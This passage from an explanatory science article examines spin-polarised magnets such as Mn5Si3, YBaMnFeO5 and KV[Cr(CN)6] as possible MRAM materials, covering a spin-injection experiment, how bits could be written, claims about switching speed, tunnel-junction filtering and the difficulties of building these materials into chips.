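The team set the state of the Mn5Si3 with a field of −2 tesla, then removed the field. A sweep between −0.05 and +0.05 tesla reversed the magnetization of the permalloy but did not change the state of the Mn5Si3, and the voltage jumped. When they repeated the procedure after a field of +2 tesla, the voltage jumped the opposite way, because the two states of the Mn5Si3 had emitted opposite spins.

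A small leftover ferromagnetic moment could in principle do the same. The team found that any such moment was at most 0.025 Bohr magnetons per manganese atom. They also ran the current along the Mn5Si3 strip without sending it into the copper, and got a similar signal. A strip of permalloy, a ferromagnet, gave almost no signal when used in the same way, so ordinary ferromagnetism is an unlikely explanation.

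The device worked at 100 K (−173 °C). Its signal disappeared near 200 K, and the film loses its magnetic order at about 240 K. The team calculated that the current in Mn5Si3 has a spin polarisation of 6.5% to 10%, compared with 35% to 40% in permalloy. Nature's *正味の磁化を持たない磁性体からのスピン注入*, a short summary in Japanese, overstates the polarisation by calling it comparable to that of ferromagnets.

The measured signal was smaller still, because only current flowing in the plane of this film is spin-polarised. Spins could therefore leave only through the strip's thin side edge, which cut the signal about tenfold. A Luttinger-compensated magnet can polarise current flowing in any direction, so spins could leave through its whole top surface.

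Physicists disagree about why Mn5Si3 behaves this way. Mencos and colleagues attribute the result to altermagnetism, but they didn't measure how the magnetic moments in the film are arranged. *Landau theory and exchange instabilities in Mn5Si3* (2026) argues that strain does not make the compound an altermagnet. The signal reverses whichever explanation is right. UNIST, a South Korean university, also reports a spin signal that reverses with the magnetic state in ruthenium dioxide, whose magnetism is also disputed.

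Agencia SINC's *Logran leer eléctricamente la información magnética oculta de un nuevo material* suggests that the effect could lead to denser and faster memories. Mencos and colleagues call their device a proof of concept and say such designs can't compete with vertical junctions.

### Writing without a net moment

Setting the Mn5Si3 took a magnetic field of 2 tesla, about 40,000 times the Earth's, which is far too strong to produce separately for each bit on a chip. Spin currents are more practical because they act on the atoms' individual moments, which are large even when they add up to zero.

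The incoming electrons act equally on both sublattices of an ordinary antiferromagnet, but in a Luttinger-compensated magnet they would probably interact more with one metal than with the other. They could turn that metal's moments, and exchange would turn the other sublattice as well. Reversing the current should then write the opposite state. Physicists have used currents to switch films of cobalt and terbium with compositions near the one at which the two metals' moments cancel, which suggests that the method can work.

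The candidates conduct so poorly that a current through a heavy-metal strip would suit them better than one through the magnet itself. Experimenters have used such a strip to switch thulium iron garnet, an insulating ferrimagnet.

A voltage might write data with less heat. Jungwirth and colleagues describe predicted altermagnets that are also ferroelectric, meaning that a voltage can reverse their electric polarisation. Reversing the polarisation would also reverse the spin splitting. Neither candidate is known to be ferroelectric.

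### Is switching really a thousand times faster?

The factor of a thousand that Vals AI gives comes from comparing the natural frequencies of typical ferromagnets and antiferromagnets. For two magnets whose crystals hold the moments in place equally firmly, the ratio is

√(2B_E/B_A)

Here B_E expresses the exchange force between the sublattices as a magnetic field, and B_A expresses how strongly the crystal holds the moments in place. If YBaMnFeO5 orders at 400 K, B_E is about 250 tesla. If the crystal holds the moments just strongly enough for the 20-nanometre bit to last ten years, B_A is about 0.25 tesla. The ratio is then about 45, and the natural frequency about 300 gigahertz. That would still be very fast for a memory, but a thousand looks optimistic for this material.

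The best evidence for fast writing comes from CuMnAs, an ordinary antiferromagnet of copper, manganese and arsenic. According to Jungwirth and colleagues, experimenters built memory bits from it that worked at room temperature and that a computer could control through a USB port. Experimenters later wrote to the material with pulses of about a picosecond, a trillionth of a second.

Unlike in a ferromagnet, shortening the pulse did not raise the energy needed. For pulses shorter than about a nanosecond, the current a ferromagnet needs is inversely proportional to the pulse length. The rate of heating rises with the square of the current, so a picosecond pulse takes about a thousand times as much energy as a nanosecond one.

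But CuMnAs may not have switched the way a memory based on either candidate would. One of its writing methods heats the material almost to its ordering temperature and leaves it in one of many disordered patterns, rather than one of two distinct states. Writing also took about 10 meV per atom, or roughly 1,000 eV for a bit of 100,000 atoms, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 0.018 eV for erasing a bit at room temperature.

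An experiment on TmFeO3, an insulating oxide of thulium and iron, came closer to the minimum. A picosecond pulse turned its moments using about 1 meV per atom, but this happened only at low temperature, and the moments didn't stay in their new direction. Neither experiment quickly reversed a spin-sorting magnet between two stable states, which is what the candidates would have to do.

### Getting a current through a wide gap

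YBaMnFeO5's calculated gap of 2.35 eV is so wide that a pure crystal at room temperature would have roughly one free electron per cubic centimetre, compared with about 10 billion in pure silicon. The material therefore needs doping to carry the reading current.

Replacing 5% of the yttrium with calcium, which gives up one electron fewer, would create one hole for every 20 formula units. If all the holes had the same spin, the net moment would be 0.05 Bohr magnetons per formula unit. The magnetisation would then be roughly 300 times weaker than that of the CoFeB in present junctions, so the stray field should stay weak. Making the holes move is probably harder, since they may hop only slowly.

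The alternative is to leave the crystal undoped and use it as the barrier in a tunnel junction. Its conduction band starts at different energies for the two spins, so one spin faces a lower barrier. The chance of tunnelling through a film of thickness d is roughly

exp(−2κd)

where κ is proportional to the square root of the barrier's height. Unpolarised electrons from an ordinary metal would come out mostly with the favoured spin. Reversing both sublattices would change which spin that is, and a second magnetic layer could detect the change.

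The table assumes a barrier of 1.2 eV for the favoured spin, about half the gap of YBaMnFeO5.

| Film thickness | Spin polarisation, 100 meV window | Spin polarisation, 260 meV window | Current compared with 1 nm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 nm | 22% | 52% | 1 |
| 2 nm | 43% | 82% | 1/75,000 |
| 3 nm | 60% | 94% | About 1 in 6 billion |

A thicker film filters better but passes far less current, so a fast memory would probably need one between 1 and 2 nanometres thick. A 1-nanometre film of KV[Cr(CN)6] is only about two of its small cubes deep. Atoms at the surfaces have fewer neighbours to interact with magnetically, so such a film would lose its magnetic order at a lower temperature than a large crystal.

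Both candidates probably have an advantage here over Guo and colleagues' cyanides. The gap edges of those cyanides have opposite spins, so tunnelling via the filled band would work against tunnelling via the empty one.

### Building either material into a chip

Manufacturers usually add MRAM among a chip's metal wires, after making the transistors. From then on, the chip can't get much hotter than 400 °C. Films of oxides like YBaMnFeO5 usually grow at 600 to 800 °C on a crystal with matching atomic spacing, and the wiring layers contain no such crystal. Growing the film on a separate wafer and then transferring it to the chip could get around both problems.

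Once in place, the oxide should survive 400 °C fairly well, because its metal atoms move slowly at that temperature. Oxygen moves more easily, so the film would need a sealed coating to keep its composition fixed.

KV[Cr(CN)6] has almost the opposite problems. Its films can be grown electrochemically without high temperatures, but heat or a vacuum can drive water out of the crystals. Dhami, Colin and colleagues (*Water, vacancies, and competing exchange interactions in Prussian blue analogues*, 2026) studied related compounds with neutrons at up to 450 K (177 °C) and describe magnetic transitions caused by water loss. The standard steps for adding metal contacts could also remove the water. Mencos and colleagues, for example, deposited their copper in an ultra-high vacuum.

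Clean contacts matter too. Mencos and colleagues saw a sizeable signal only in devices whose side edges they had etched carefully. Air would quickly oxidise the V2+ at an exposed surface of the cyanide, where the electrons have to cross. Chip factories also try to keep potassium away from transistors, because its ions drift through insulating layers and change the voltage at which the transistors switch.

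| Hurdle | YBaMnFeO5 | KV[Cr(CN)6] |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growing a film | Hot, on a matching crystal | Near room temperature, from solution |
| 400 °C during manufacture | Probably survives if sealed | Would lose its water and probably decompose |
| Air | May take up oxygen when hot | V2+ oxidises easily |
| Chip running at 85 °C | Depends on its true ordering temperature | Very little margin |

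Heat in use may rule out the cyanide, KV[Cr(CN)6], even if a factory could protect it during manufacture. At 85 °C it would be at 95% of its ordering temperature, where mean-field theory predicts that each atom's average magnetic moment is only about a third of its low-temperature value. Chips for cars, one of MRAM's present markets, often have to work at 125 °C, which is above the ordering temperature. Soldering the chip to a circuit board, at about 250 °C, would erase any data already on it. The cyanide is therefore better suited to a laboratory test of spin sorting than to a commercial memory.
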